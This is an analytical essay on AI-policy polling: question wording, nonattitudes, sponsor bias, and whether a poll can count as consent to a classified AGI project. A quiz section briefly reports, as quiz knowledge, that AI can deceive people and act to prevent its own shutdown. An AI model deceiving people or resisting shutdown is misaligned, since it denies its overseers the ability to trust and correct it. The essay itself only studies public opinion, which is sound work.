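The institute also asked voters to choose between a data center with guardrails and one without. Voters preferred guardrails by 73 percent to 6, and the institute concluded that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans "accept" a local data center with guardrails. But the question gave voters no option to refuse the data center, so the result shows only that they prefer one with guardrails to one without.

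A poll on a government AGI project would have the same problem. The same voters might favor the project by a wide margin over "companies race to build AGI with no rules" but prefer "companies build it under binding rules" to the project, so a sponsor could get the result it wanted by choosing which alternative to offer.

Mentioning safeguards can have a similar effect when a question describes only one policy. In the 2024 poll by Dupont and colleagues, 37 percent of Americans supported using AI to diagnose patients. Support was 61 percent if patients could choose whether to use it and 70 percent if a human doctor double-checked the result. Two thirds were opposed if patients had no choice. A government project described as having independent inspectors would probably get much more support than the same project described without them.

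### Opinions about laws that don't exist

A forced choice also assumes that the respondent has a preference to report. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) argued that a large part of the public has no preference on many political issues. He compared the answers that the same American voters gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The national totals barely moved, but many individuals switched sides. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes should have built up over time, and the answers four years apart should have matched less well.

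Converse explained this with a model in which some people have a fixed opinion and the rest in effect flip a coin at every interview. Half of the guessers will switch sides between two interviews and half will give the same answer by chance, so the share of guessers is twice the share of people who switch. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the model and the evidence for and against it.

Suppose 20 percent of people switch answers between the first and second interviews. The model implies that 40 percent are guessing, and that half of them gave the same answer twice by chance. At the third interview, the switchers should be no more likely than chance to repeat their second answer, and the same should be true of a quarter of the 80 percent who didn't switch (20 ÷ 80). The model's prediction was almost exactly right on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business,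 and close on the others.

In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews and concluded that most of the inconsistency came from poor questions, not from the respondents. Even a person with a firm opinion might answer such questions differently on different days. Smith found substantial support for the idea that many survey answers come from people with no real opinion. But he doubted that people either have an opinion or don't, because many have weak or half-formed views.

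Questions about things that don't exist show most clearly that people make up opinions. Around 1980, researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and a third took a side. When YouGov later repeated the experiment in Britain, 9 percent wanted to repeal the act and 9 percent wanted to keep it, according to the journalist Jonathan Jones in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* Sturgis and Smith's *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010) also found that a significant minority of Britons would evaluate policy issues that didn't exist.

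YouGov also tested what happens when a party takes a position on the imaginary law. Without any cue, 12 percent of Labour voters favored repeal and 11 percent opposed it. When the question mentioned that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10 percent favored it and 24 percent opposed it. When it named Labour politicians instead, 19 percent were in favor and 4 percent opposed. The groups were small, but an American version found a stronger effect, in which 39 percent of Republicans opposed repeal after hearing that Barack Obama favored it. A similar effect may explain why Republican support for an AI stock fund fell when Verasight named Bernie Sanders.

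People sometimes base invented opinions on what a name suggests. In another experiment, Americans gave views on the Monetary Control Act, a real but extremely obscure law. Smith reports that many of them wanted to curb inflation and assumed from the name that the law would do so, when it actually dealt with bank regulation. Similarly, a respondent who knows nothing about a proposed "Manhattan Project for AI" can still judge it by how she feels about the atomic bomb, the government or beating China.

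An explicit "don't know" option removes many of these answers. In experiments Smith cites, it typically raised the share with no opinion by 20 to 25 percentage points. When a 1978 national survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7 percent said they didn't know if that answer wasn't offered, compared with 22.4 percent if it was. But in the election studies of 1956 and 1960, between a third and two fifths of those who took no side were torn between the two sides. Undecided people could similarly have chosen RAND's "none of the above", along with people who had no view.

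### Do opinions about AI hold steady?

Since 2023, several researchers have repeated AI questions to see whether the answers change. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities, using versions of other pollsters' questions (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). The question about pausing some AI research came from a YouGov poll conducted shortly before, and the others came from a January poll by Monmouth University.

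| Answer | Earlier poll | Elsey and Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause on some AI research | 58–61% (YouGov) | 51% |
| A federal agency should regulate AI as it does drugs | 55% (Monmouth) | 70% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 9% (Monmouth) | 48% |
| AI will do more harm than good | 41% (Monmouth) | 31% |

Majorities supported a pause and a regulator in every version, but whether more people expected good or harm from AI depended on the version. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which probably brought menacing robots to mind. It also offered fewer answers that leaned toward good or harm, and 46 percent of its respondents expected equal amounts of both, compared with 19 percent in Elsey and Moss's survey. Elsey and Moss warned that questions about such a new subject can produce "pseudo-opinions", or non-attitudes.

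People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Overall, 50 percent agreed and 20 percent disagreed. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

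Second Raven goes too far in concluding that the way people thought about AI entirely determined their answers. People who dislike AI may be more likely to mention society when they explain their answers. But the interviews suggest that many people have a chatbot in mind when they answer a question about "AI", and a favorable view of a chatbot is weak evidence of how they view a secret laboratory.

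National opinion has changed gradually. For *Support for AI Development* (2026), the sociologist Jason Jones has asked 11 new people every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to 3, average support was 0.99 in the first month, rose until about April 2025, and then fell to 0.46 by May 2026. He argues that this contradicts stories of extreme swings.

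His data can't show whether individuals have stable opinions, because he recruits different people each day. In Converse's interviews, the totals were also steady, even though many individuals switched sides. Testing Converse's model on AI would require interviewing the same people at least three times and counting how many changed sides each time. A limited search found no study that had done this for AI policy.

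### What people know about AI

In the May 2024 poll by Dupont and colleagues, 44 percent of Americans were unaware that leading AI labs were trying to create superintelligence, and 23 percent thought trying was a good idea. Only 32 percent were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work. Another question found that 28 percent thought an AI as smart as a human already existed, and those people might well think the goal of a project to build AGI had already been met. Awareness has probably grown since the poll.

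The survey the Future of Life Institute published in 2025 tested knowledge more directly. Bryson Gillette asked its 2,000 respondents 16 questions about what AI can already do. Twenty-four percent got at least 12 right, 61 percent got between 8 and 11, and 15 percent got 7 or fewer. Most knew that AI can recommend films and that it can't feel genuine emotions. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

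| View | High scorers | Middle scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons are a good reason not to | 69% | 61% | 52% |
| Power for whoever creates it is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |

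People who knew more found both the benefits and the risks more persuasive. They also distinguished more between the arguments. The share of high scorers who called each of the seven possible benefits of expert-level AI a good reason ranged from 54 to 91 percent, compared with 54 to 68 percent among low scorers. More guessing among low scorers would produce this pattern, but they may also have had sincere, moderate views about everything on the list.

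The quiz exaggerates the link between knowledge and worry, because it counts the belief that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown as knowledge. People who fear AI are likely to get those questions right even if they know little else. The result also changes when people rate their own knowledge. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46 percent supported unrestricted development, compared with 39 percent of low scorers on the quiz. Advocates of faster development and advocates of caution could therefore both claim that knowledgeable people agree with them, the first by citing self-ratings and the second by citing quiz scores.

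### What a long introduction does

When respondents know little about a subject, a poll can explain it before asking questions. Bryson Gillette first had its respondents read a long description of "Superhuman AI". According to the description, such systems could make discoveries far beyond the ability of human researchers, outmaneuver human organizations in business or in a military campaign, and improve themselves. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build one, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks". The description ended with proponents' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

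Having respondents read a briefing before they answer gives everyone the same definition and tells them about the companies' goal. But respondents then know more than the public they represent, so their answers are better evidence of what people would think after reading that briefing than of what people think now. The choice of details also matters, because a briefing about cheaper medicine and an American lead over China could be just as accurate and leave people more hopeful.

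In this survey, 64 percent wanted companies either never to develop superhuman AI or to develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable, compared with 56 percent for expert-level AI. Some of the difference surely reflects the greater power of superhuman AI, but some may come from the descriptions, since the text on expert-level AI used more familiar examples, such as diagnosing illness and teaching university courses. Splitting the sample between a long and a short description of the same system would separate the two causes.

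A briefing with arguments on both sides is a fairer test. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a survey that took this approach with 1,202 adults in summer 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties ultimately favored five proposals to regulate AI, according to the University of Maryland (2025), where the program is based. A similar briefing on a classified project would be harder to write, since the strongest arguments on either side might depend on secret information.

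### Who answers

Some opt-in samples contain few older people. Jones recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 5 percent of his respondents were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults.

Those older respondents may be unusual as well as few. In Jones's data, older people support AI development more than younger people do. But in the AI Policy Institute's weighted sample, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. The two questions differ, and someone can worry about AI while wanting it to advance. Still, older people who do paid tasks on a research website are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. Giving their answers more weight would bring the sample's age balance closer to the population's but make this bias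 worse.

In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, weights ranged from 0.13 to 2.36, so one respondent's answers could count about 18 times as much as another's.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which uses a probability panel, found early in 2026 that 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42 percent expected a negative one. It also found that 65 percent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, which is close to the results of many opt-in polls. The type of panel therefore seems to affect answers about regulation less than answers about general feelings toward AI, though the questions differ too much to be certain.

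### Who pays for the poll

Sponsors influence results mainly through the questions they choose. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 86 percent of voters preferred an approach focused on protecting children from dangers online, while 7 percent preferred one that generally avoids regulation to pursue growth and innovation. The group was campaigning against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Someone could want to protect children and still think Congress should write the rules, so the 86 percent may not all oppose the proposal.

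ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Blue Rose Research, which found that 64 percent of voters agreed that an economy "already rigged for the elite" was using new technology to stack the deck further. ITIF also objects that Blue Rose gave much more prominence to the 69 percent who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful than to the nearly even split between optimists (44 percent) and pessimists (41 percent) about AI's future. ITIF is right that the wording is loaded, but it is less convincing when it dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, since several companies say they are trying to build it.

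The AI Policy Institute claims to avoid "advocacy-push items", but one of its statements combined two claims, that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. Eighty-four percent agreed. Voters who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to be careful could not express that view by agreeing or disagreeing. People also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. In the poll by Dupont and colleagues, 60 percent agreed that the country should move cautiously before creating new AI laws, but majorities also wanted ten AI policies introduced immediately.

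That poll was more favorable to the industry. The director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote its foreword, which argued that the United States must stay on the frontier of AI. When asked about China, more respondents favored speed than caution. A month later, the AI Policy Institute, which wants more caution, found the reverse, so each result matched the views of the people who presented it.

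People may see a survey as biased even when its questions are meant to be neutral. Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against blocking state AI laws. They tried to word every question neutrally, but several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favor of the AI industry.

### When many polls agree

The best reply to these objections is that polls with different sponsors, samples and wordings keep finding majorities for regulation. In the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, political scientists report that 58 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Public Citizen lists two more such polls, by YouGov in September 2024 and Noble Predictive Insights in April 2025. Public Citizen wants more regulation, so it had a reason to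 leave out unfavorable polls, but neither pollster is an advocacy group.

| Poll | Who asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb County Courier | Political scientists | Strictly regulate AI | 58% |
| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Polling firm, with a pro-industry foreword | Make companies disclose details of their models and safety tests | 60% |
| Noble, in Public Citizen, 2025 | Polling firm | Government should regulate AI | 64% |
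| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | University | Government has done too little | 65% |
| YouGov, in Public Citizen, 2024 | Polling firm | More regulation of the AI industry | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Group that favors caution | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78% |

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 1,800 questions from 218 studies for GovAI and similarly found that the public generally supports careful governance of AI, although results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They also found only low to middling trust in governments and technology companies to govern AI well.

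This agreement makes it very unlikely that one biased question produced the majority for rules. It also supports the finding that people want testing before release, which many pollsters have asked about in different ways. The size of the majority for rules is still uncertain, since shares in the table range from 58 to 78 percent. The agreement doesn't support findings whose direction changes between polls, such as those on rivalry with China, where Swartz reports the opposite result to Dupont and colleagues.

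Polls on state control rarely overlap enough for their results to be checked against one another. RAND's finding of weak support for the government operating advanced AI comes from a single question, as does Verasight's finding of 69 percent support for a public stake in AI companies. Different answer options might have changed either result as much as the added guardrails changed support for the AI ban. There is no set of differently worded polls on a classified project to compare.

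Majority support for a policy does not show that people feel strongly about it. Elsey and Moss found majorities for a pause and for a regulator, but 72 percent of respondents in the same survey worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. Concern has grown since 2023, but a majority made up largely of people who seldom think about AI could change quickly if a president announced a national project and the parties took sides.

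## Can a favorable poll count as consent to a classified project?

A favorable poll would not amount to consent to a classified AGI project. It would show that many people approve of the idea, which matters in politics, but consent means giving permission, and people who answer a pollster don't give anyone permission. Better wording or a better sample would not change that. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people who can't learn what a project is doing can't give informed permission or tell when to withdraw it. Congress could come much closer than a survey to consenting on the public's behalf, though secrecy weakens that consent too.

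### The case for counting a poll as consent

The argument that a poll is enough goes like this:

1. A majority of a representative sample favors a classified government project to build AGI.
2. A majority of the public therefore favors it.
3. A democratic government should do what a majority of the public favors.
4. The public has therefore consented to the project.

No known poll has found the majority the argument assumes. Suppose one found 60 percent in favor, and suppose those respondents held settled opinions rather than answering without a real view.

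Random sampling lets pollsters infer the public's opinions from a sample, but not the public's consent. If 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen patients would agree to an operation, about 60 percent of all patients probably would too. But a surgeon still isn't allowed to operate on a patient nobody asked, because one patient can't consent for another. Someone who thinks a favorable poll counts as consent could answer that surgery is a private matter, whereas a country has to decide collectively whether to build AGI, so the majority's view should bind the minority.

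That answer relies on majority rule, which John Locke defended in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). In Locke's account, people first agree, one by one, to form a community. By joining, each accepts the majority's decisions, since illness, business and conflicting interests make unanimity almost impossible. The majority decides in assemblies that the law has empowered to act. A survey firm isn't such an assembly, and its respondents don't know they are deciding anything. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) also argues in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* that majority consent fits badly with the rest of Locke's theory, in which only a person's own consent can place him under a government's power. Simmons reads Locke, with some hesitation, as letting a majority bind only the founders of a state when they choose its form of government.

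In a modern democracy, majority opinion gives the government a reason to act, but the government still has to act through its legislature and within its constitution. Majority support in a poll for searching homes without warrants, for example, would not make the searches lawful.

The weakest part of the argument is the conclusion, which treats favoring a project as consenting to it. Simmons separates two senses of "consent": an attitude of approval, and an act that changes what somebody else has a right to do. A woman may think it would be good for her neighbor to use her ladder, but he has no right to take it until she lends it to him. If she lends it reluctantly, he has the right even though she disapproves. Polls measure the attitude, which for Simmons has no bearing on anyone's rights or obligations.

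### What consent requires

Simmons defines consent as giving another person a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. Philosophers who write about consent to government mostly agree on several conditions for it. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, lists three: the person acts voluntarily, she knows that she is consenting and roughly to what, and she intends to consent. The knowledge condition requires both that she has information and that her permission is specific enough for people to tell what it covers.

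Philosophers agree less about whether a person must also be able to withdraw consent. A patient can stop a treatment halfway, but Locke thought that anyone who expressly joined a commonwealth belonged to it for good, unless the government collapsed or expelled him. Medical consent is the better model for a classified project, because the project might run for years and change its aims.

| Condition | Answering a poll | Voting for a representative |
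|---|---|---|
| Informed | Usually a few sentences of description | News and campaigns, but little about secret programs |
| Specific | Approval of a general idea | Choice of a person who then decides thousands of matters |
| Voluntary | Yes | Yes, though with few candidates |
| Revocable | No way to withdraw an answer once the survey closes | Yes, at the next election |
| Act meant to give permission | No | Partly, since it puts someone in office |

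Polls meet the voluntariness condition for consent well, because respondents can refuse to take part or stop halfway without penalty. They fall furthest short on the condition that the act be meant to give permission. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* quotes Raz's own definition, on which people consent when they act in the belief that doing so will change what someone else may or must do, and that observers will understand the act that way. Hardly any respondent believes that ticking "support" gives the NSA a right it lacked before, or that ticking "oppose" forbids anything.

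Voting comes closer to consent than answering a poll does, because a ballot has a legal effect and the voter knows it. The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons disagrees because he thinks the average voter does not intend to consent to anything.

Simmons is probably too strict here. Puryear describes entering a port terminal in Barbados, where a sign warned that entry counted as consent to a search. He only wanted to reach the city, but he knew the rule and walked in freely, so he consented. A voter who knows what an election is for may authorize the winner to hold office in the same way, without thinking about consent. But she hasn't authorized every program the winner later supports, especially not one that no candidate was allowed to mention.

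Simmons finds that in most modern states, consent binds only a very small minority of citizens. By that standard, Americans haven't consented even to the highway system, so a secret AGI project's failure to meet these conditions would prove little. The conditions are more useful as matters of degree. Citizens can find out what a highway department builds, complain about it, and vote against the officials responsible, but they lose much of that ability when a project is classified.

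### Consent by staying quiet

A defender of the project could say that consent doesn't need an explicit act. According to Locke, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways gives "tacit consent" to obey its laws while there. On this view, Americans accept their government's lawful decisions, including decisions to keep secrets, by living in the country.

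Simmons replies that Locke mistook something else for consent. People who enjoy a state's roads and police may owe it something out of fairness or gratitude, but they haven't given it permission. Silence can express consent, Simmons thinks, as when a chairman proposes moving a meeting, asks for objections and hears none. But silence counts only if several things are true:

- The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
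- There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- The person knows when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

If the chairman required objectors to cut off an arm, their silence would not count as consent. David Hume had made a similar point about residence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts. Someone carried onto a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the ocean, does not accept the captain's authority by staying aboard.

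If the government hides a project's existence, the public's silence can't count as consent, because nobody knows there is anything to object to. Silence about an announced project could come closer to consent. For example, Congress might publish a bill to create the project and invite comments for three months, although most Americans would never hear of the invitation.

Puryear defends tacit consent with a more generous test than Simmons's. He doesn't require people to intend to consent, only that they could reasonably be expected to know they were consenting. Someone who orders a meal without realizing that restaurants charge for food still has to pay if he should have known. A hidden project fails even this test, because the public couldn't have been expected to know about it. An announced project with secret details might pass, since Puryear requires people to know what they are consenting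 to only "at some level of generality".

### What the public would say if it knew

A defender might instead claim that the public would approve if it could see the classified evidence about China. Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning in *The Original Position* (1973), writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He was responding to John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society.

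In one of his examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One player wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player says that the second would have agreed to this rule if someone had proposed it before the game. He probably would have, but that shows only that the rule is fair, which the first player could have argued directly. If a secret AGI project is wise, its defenders can likewise make that case, but adding that the public would agree does not give them permission.

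Dworkin also imagines a man who doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable and would sell it for $100. He learns its value on Tuesday. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday doesn't justify forcing him to sell at that price on Wednesday. People who answer a poll before they learn about a project's risks are in the same position as the owner on Monday. Officials might later remind angry citizens that 60 percent had backed the idea, but people gave that support without knowing the facts that caused the anger.

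Dworkin does allow that hypothetical agreement can matter when nobody can ask the person concerned. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. This is the best comparison for a defender of secrecy, since officials may be unable to tell the American public about a project without also telling China. A poll could help show what the public would have said. But the man's emergency ends within hours, while an AGI project could last for years as public opinion changed. Unlike the unconscious man, the public can also answer questions, so officials could at least ask it whether to build AGI and what kinds of secrets to allow.

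A defender of the project could also argue that it doesn't need the public's agreement. Consent to something wrong, such as one's own enslavement, has no force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund argues that a refusal should have no force either when refusing is wrong. If the public had a duty to accept the project, its failure to agree wouldn't matter. Some critics doubt that this is a theory of consent at all. The defender would also have to show that the project was morally necessary, which a poll could not do.

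### What secrecy takes away

Secrecy does the most damage to people's ability to give informed consent and to withdraw it. Even if officials announce the project and classify only its details, citizens can't tell whether the AI is failing its safety tests or the agency has started using it on Americans.

A citizen can withdraw permission only if she learns something that changes her mind, she has a way to act on it, and the project can stop. Secrecy keeps her from learning the new facts, so although elections continue, she has no reason to vote differently.

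A classified AGI project could also become impossible to stop before the public objects to it. If superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects, officials may by then hold a system so powerful that nobody can make them give it up. Congress can still shut down most other secret programs, even when they leak years late.

### Approving the rules without knowing the secrets

People sometimes consent to having information withheld from them. Volunteers in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. They know the rules of the trial, outsiders monitor the results, and any volunteer can quit.

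The political theorist Dennis Thompson has a similar idea about government, often called second-order publicity. Officials can keep a secret while openly debating what kinds of secrets they may keep and why. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) reinterprets Thompson's position, arguing that the public's right to government information has limits, and that within those limits the state may keep secrets. Mokrosinska's *State Secrecy and Democracy* (2023) argues, with qualifications, that the state can justify withholding information and that secrecy can be a legitimate use of democratic authority. The Manhattan Project is one of her examples. But her *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022) examines the claim that secrecy is necessary when a state's basic interests are at stake, and its title suggests that necessity doesn't make secrecy legitimate.

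Thompson also suggests that citizens might consent to some secret policies "if they had the opportunity". Dworkin's objection applies to this agreement because it is hypothetical. An actual law would avoid the objection. Congress could specify what an AGI project may classify, which outsiders may see everything, and when the law expires. Citizens could read the law, argue about it and press for its repeal. Pollsters could also ask about it, and respondents would be judging a text that anyone can check.

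This is a good reply for a project that the government has announced, but it has two weaknesses. Americans have long lived with rules that hide the names of spies and the designs of warheads, but they might not accept the same rules for a system that could outthink them. Citizens also can't easily see whether officials follow the rules. For example, voters learned about improper searches of the Section 702 database only after details came out.

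### Letting Congress consent

Congress can give permission in a way that poll respondents can't. When it votes to fund a project, it gives officials legal authority to spend that they would otherwise lack, and its members know this. If they have been fully briefed, they also know what they are approving. They can refuse the money the next year. Such a vote meets almost every condition of consent better than a poll does, and it resembles the way Locke expected a majority to act.

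Congressional approval can stand in for public consent only if enough members know about the project. Congress funded the Manhattan Project, but only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money was for. The other members' approval was hardly more informed than a poll response.

Even when Congress is fully briefed, voters are not. If the project goes badly in secret, voters can't punish the members who backed it or reward those who privately objected. A referendum would let the public give permission directly, but the U.S. Constitution doesn't provide for national referendums, and the ballot could describe only what the government was willing to reveal.

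A defender who relies on Congress has also given up the argument that a favorable poll counts as consent. The consent now comes from a vote in Congress, and a project that had won that vote wouldn't need the poll.

### Opinion as evidence of legitimacy

The title of the RAND paper by Sargent and colleagues, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, echoes the Declaration of Independence, in which governments derive "their just powers from the consent of the governed". They argue more modestly that institutions overseeing new technologies need public support to be seen as legitimate, and that people may resist even a technically sound system if they distrust whoever runs it. Surveys can reveal such distrust early, before governments and companies have settled how AI will be governed.

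This is a sensible use of polls, but it concerns *perceived* legitimacy, meaning whether people accept an institution's authority. A popular dictator can have that acceptance without the right to rule, and an elected government can have the right to impose a tax that most people hate. Sargent and colleagues' evidence suggests that policymakers will meet little resistance in principle to some form of oversight. It doesn't suggest the same for a classified state project, because the government did poorly when they asked who should operate advanced AI.

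Secrecy limits even how well a poll can predict resistance. People don't accept or reject the authority of a program they haven't heard of, so resistance to a hidden project would begin when someone exposed it. A survey taken before then would measure how people feel about the general idea, which may differ considerably from how they feel on learning that officials had hidden the project from them.

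### What majority opposition would prove

If a poll found 60 percent against a classified AGI project, that would defeat the argument that the public has consented to the project by favoring it. It would also be evidence against the claim that the public would agree if asked. It would not prove that the project was illegitimate, because elected governments lawfully do many unpopular things, and people who oppose a project in a poll may be as poorly informed as those who support it. Their opposition isn't a formal refusal either, since poll respondents on both sides are only reporting an attitude.

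An unfavorable poll still matters more than a favorable one, because a project has to obtain the public's consent. The public hasn't consented if nobody polls it, and a favorable poll doesn't change that. An unfavorable poll, however, makes it much harder for officials to say that they had no reason to ask for consent.

If an official regards 60 percent support in a poll as consent to start a classified project, she should regard a later poll showing 40 percent support as withdrawing that consent. If she would continue regardless, she was using the first poll as an argument for the project rather than as consent.

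### Support for the parts and support for the whole

Without a poll on the whole project, advocates may try to combine results from separate questions, but those results may not show how many people support the full combination. Suppose 60 percent of people support state control, 60 percent support having the Defense Department run the project, and 60 percent support secrecy. The share who support all three could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

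In a group of 100 people, 40 oppose each feature, which makes 120 objections in total. If the same 40 people raise all of them, the other 60 support the whole package. But the objections could also be spread out so that everyone has at least one:

| People | State control | Defense Department | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Support | Support | Oppose |
| 20 | Support | Oppose | Support |
| 20 | Oppose | Support | Support |
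| 20 | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Total in support | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Here each feature has a solid majority, and nobody supports all three.

The smallest possible share of people who support all three features is the sum of the three shares minus 200 percent, or zero if that is negative. To guarantee that a majority supports all three, the shares must average more than 83.3 percent. Even 80 percent support for each feature guarantees only 40 percent support for all three.

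A pollster who asked the same people about all three features could narrow the range just by publishing how many support each pair. Suppose 50 of the 100 people support each pair. Of the 60 who support state control, 50 also support the Defense Department and 50 also support secrecy, so at least 40 (50 + 50 − 60) and at most 50 support all three. The range shrinks from 60 points to 10. The pollster could also use the individual answers to count exactly how many people support all three.

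That count could still differ from support for the project as a whole. Someone who dislikes government secrecy might accept it for AGI if she were sure that no private company would profit. Someone else might accept a military project and secrecy separately, but object to the military building AGI in secret. A good survey would therefore also ask about the project as a whole.

### Surveys that would tell more

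A conjoint experiment, the method that Lundgren and Tallberg used to compare AI rules in seven countries, could measure how control, agency and secrecy work together. Respondents would compare two invented AGI projects at a time, with these features varying at random:

- **Control:** companies under federal contract, or the government itself
- **Agency:** the Energy Department, the Defense Department, the NSA or a new civilian commission
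- **Secrecy:** no classified information, classified technical details, or a classified purpose

This gives 24 combinations (2 × 4 × 3). If 1,500 people each judged five pairs of projects, the survey would collect 15,000 judgments, or about 625 for each combination. The margin of error for a single combination would be at least ±4 points, and wider after weighting. That is precise enough to show whether secrecy reduces support for the NSA much more than for the Energy Department, which no existing poll can show. Respondents may prefer one project without accepting either, so after each pair the survey should also ask whether the government should build the chosen project.

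Conjoint experiments teach respondents little about the subject. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to teach them more through what it calls policymaking simulations, which put respondents in the position of an elected official. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) describes the procedure. Experts from each side of the debate first review the material. Respondents then read a short briefing on a proposal and evaluate arguments for and against it before recommending what their representatives should do.

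The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows why it helps to present respondents with arguments on both sides. For AI that makes major decisions about people's lives, 59 to 69 percent of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, and 77 to 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing. After considering both sides, 79 percent supported mandatory government tests for such programs. Many of them must have taken the opposing case seriously and still supported the tests, which makes the result sturdier than an answer to a single question.

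Briefings don't remove partisanship, though. Between 2024 and 2025, overall support for the tests barely moved from 81 percent, but Republican support rose from 76 to 84 percent and Democratic support fell from 88 to 81, according to the program and Voice of the People. One would expect this shift after a Republican took over the government that would run the tests. The 2024 survey covered registered voters and the 2025 survey all adults, which could explain part of the change.

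One of the 2024 simulations comes close to the question of a secret project. Respondents read that some experts fear humans could lose control of highly capable AI, and that others consider this unrealistic. They then considered a treaty that would require countries to disclose information about their large-scale AI programs and let an international agency inspect them. Seventy-seven percent wanted the United States to work toward such a treaty, including 71 percent of Republicans. A fully classified American project would violate it, but the proposal didn't mention this, and some respondents would surely have changed their minds if an opponent of the treaty had pointed it out.

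A simulation about a classified project would be the best single survey anyone could run on the subject, but it would not produce consent. It would show what Americans would recommend if they had all had the briefing, which almost none of them would have had, so their agreement would again be hypothetical. Respondents would also be judging the project without knowing its secrets, like the owner of the painting on Monday.

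Interviewing the same people again after new facts emerge would show how much the missing information had affected their answers. Researchers could ask 2,000 people about an announced AGI project, then ask them again if the government disclosed a failed safety test or a large cost overrun. If the government disclosed nothing, they could describe a realistic disclosure, labeled as hypothetical, to a random half of the sample. The other half would show how many people change their answers without new information.

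Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people who heard the bad news initially supported the project. After hearing the news, 150 of them switch to opposing it, while 90 of the 400 opponents switch to supporting it. Support falls from 60 to 54 percent, with a margin of error of about ±3 points on the change, and a newspaper could accurately report that most people still favored the project. Yet a quarter of the original supporters would have withdrawn their approval. If only a few people switched in the half that heard nothing, the news would explain most of those withdrawals. If the project were classified, these people would probably never hear the news and would keep telling pollsters they supported the project.
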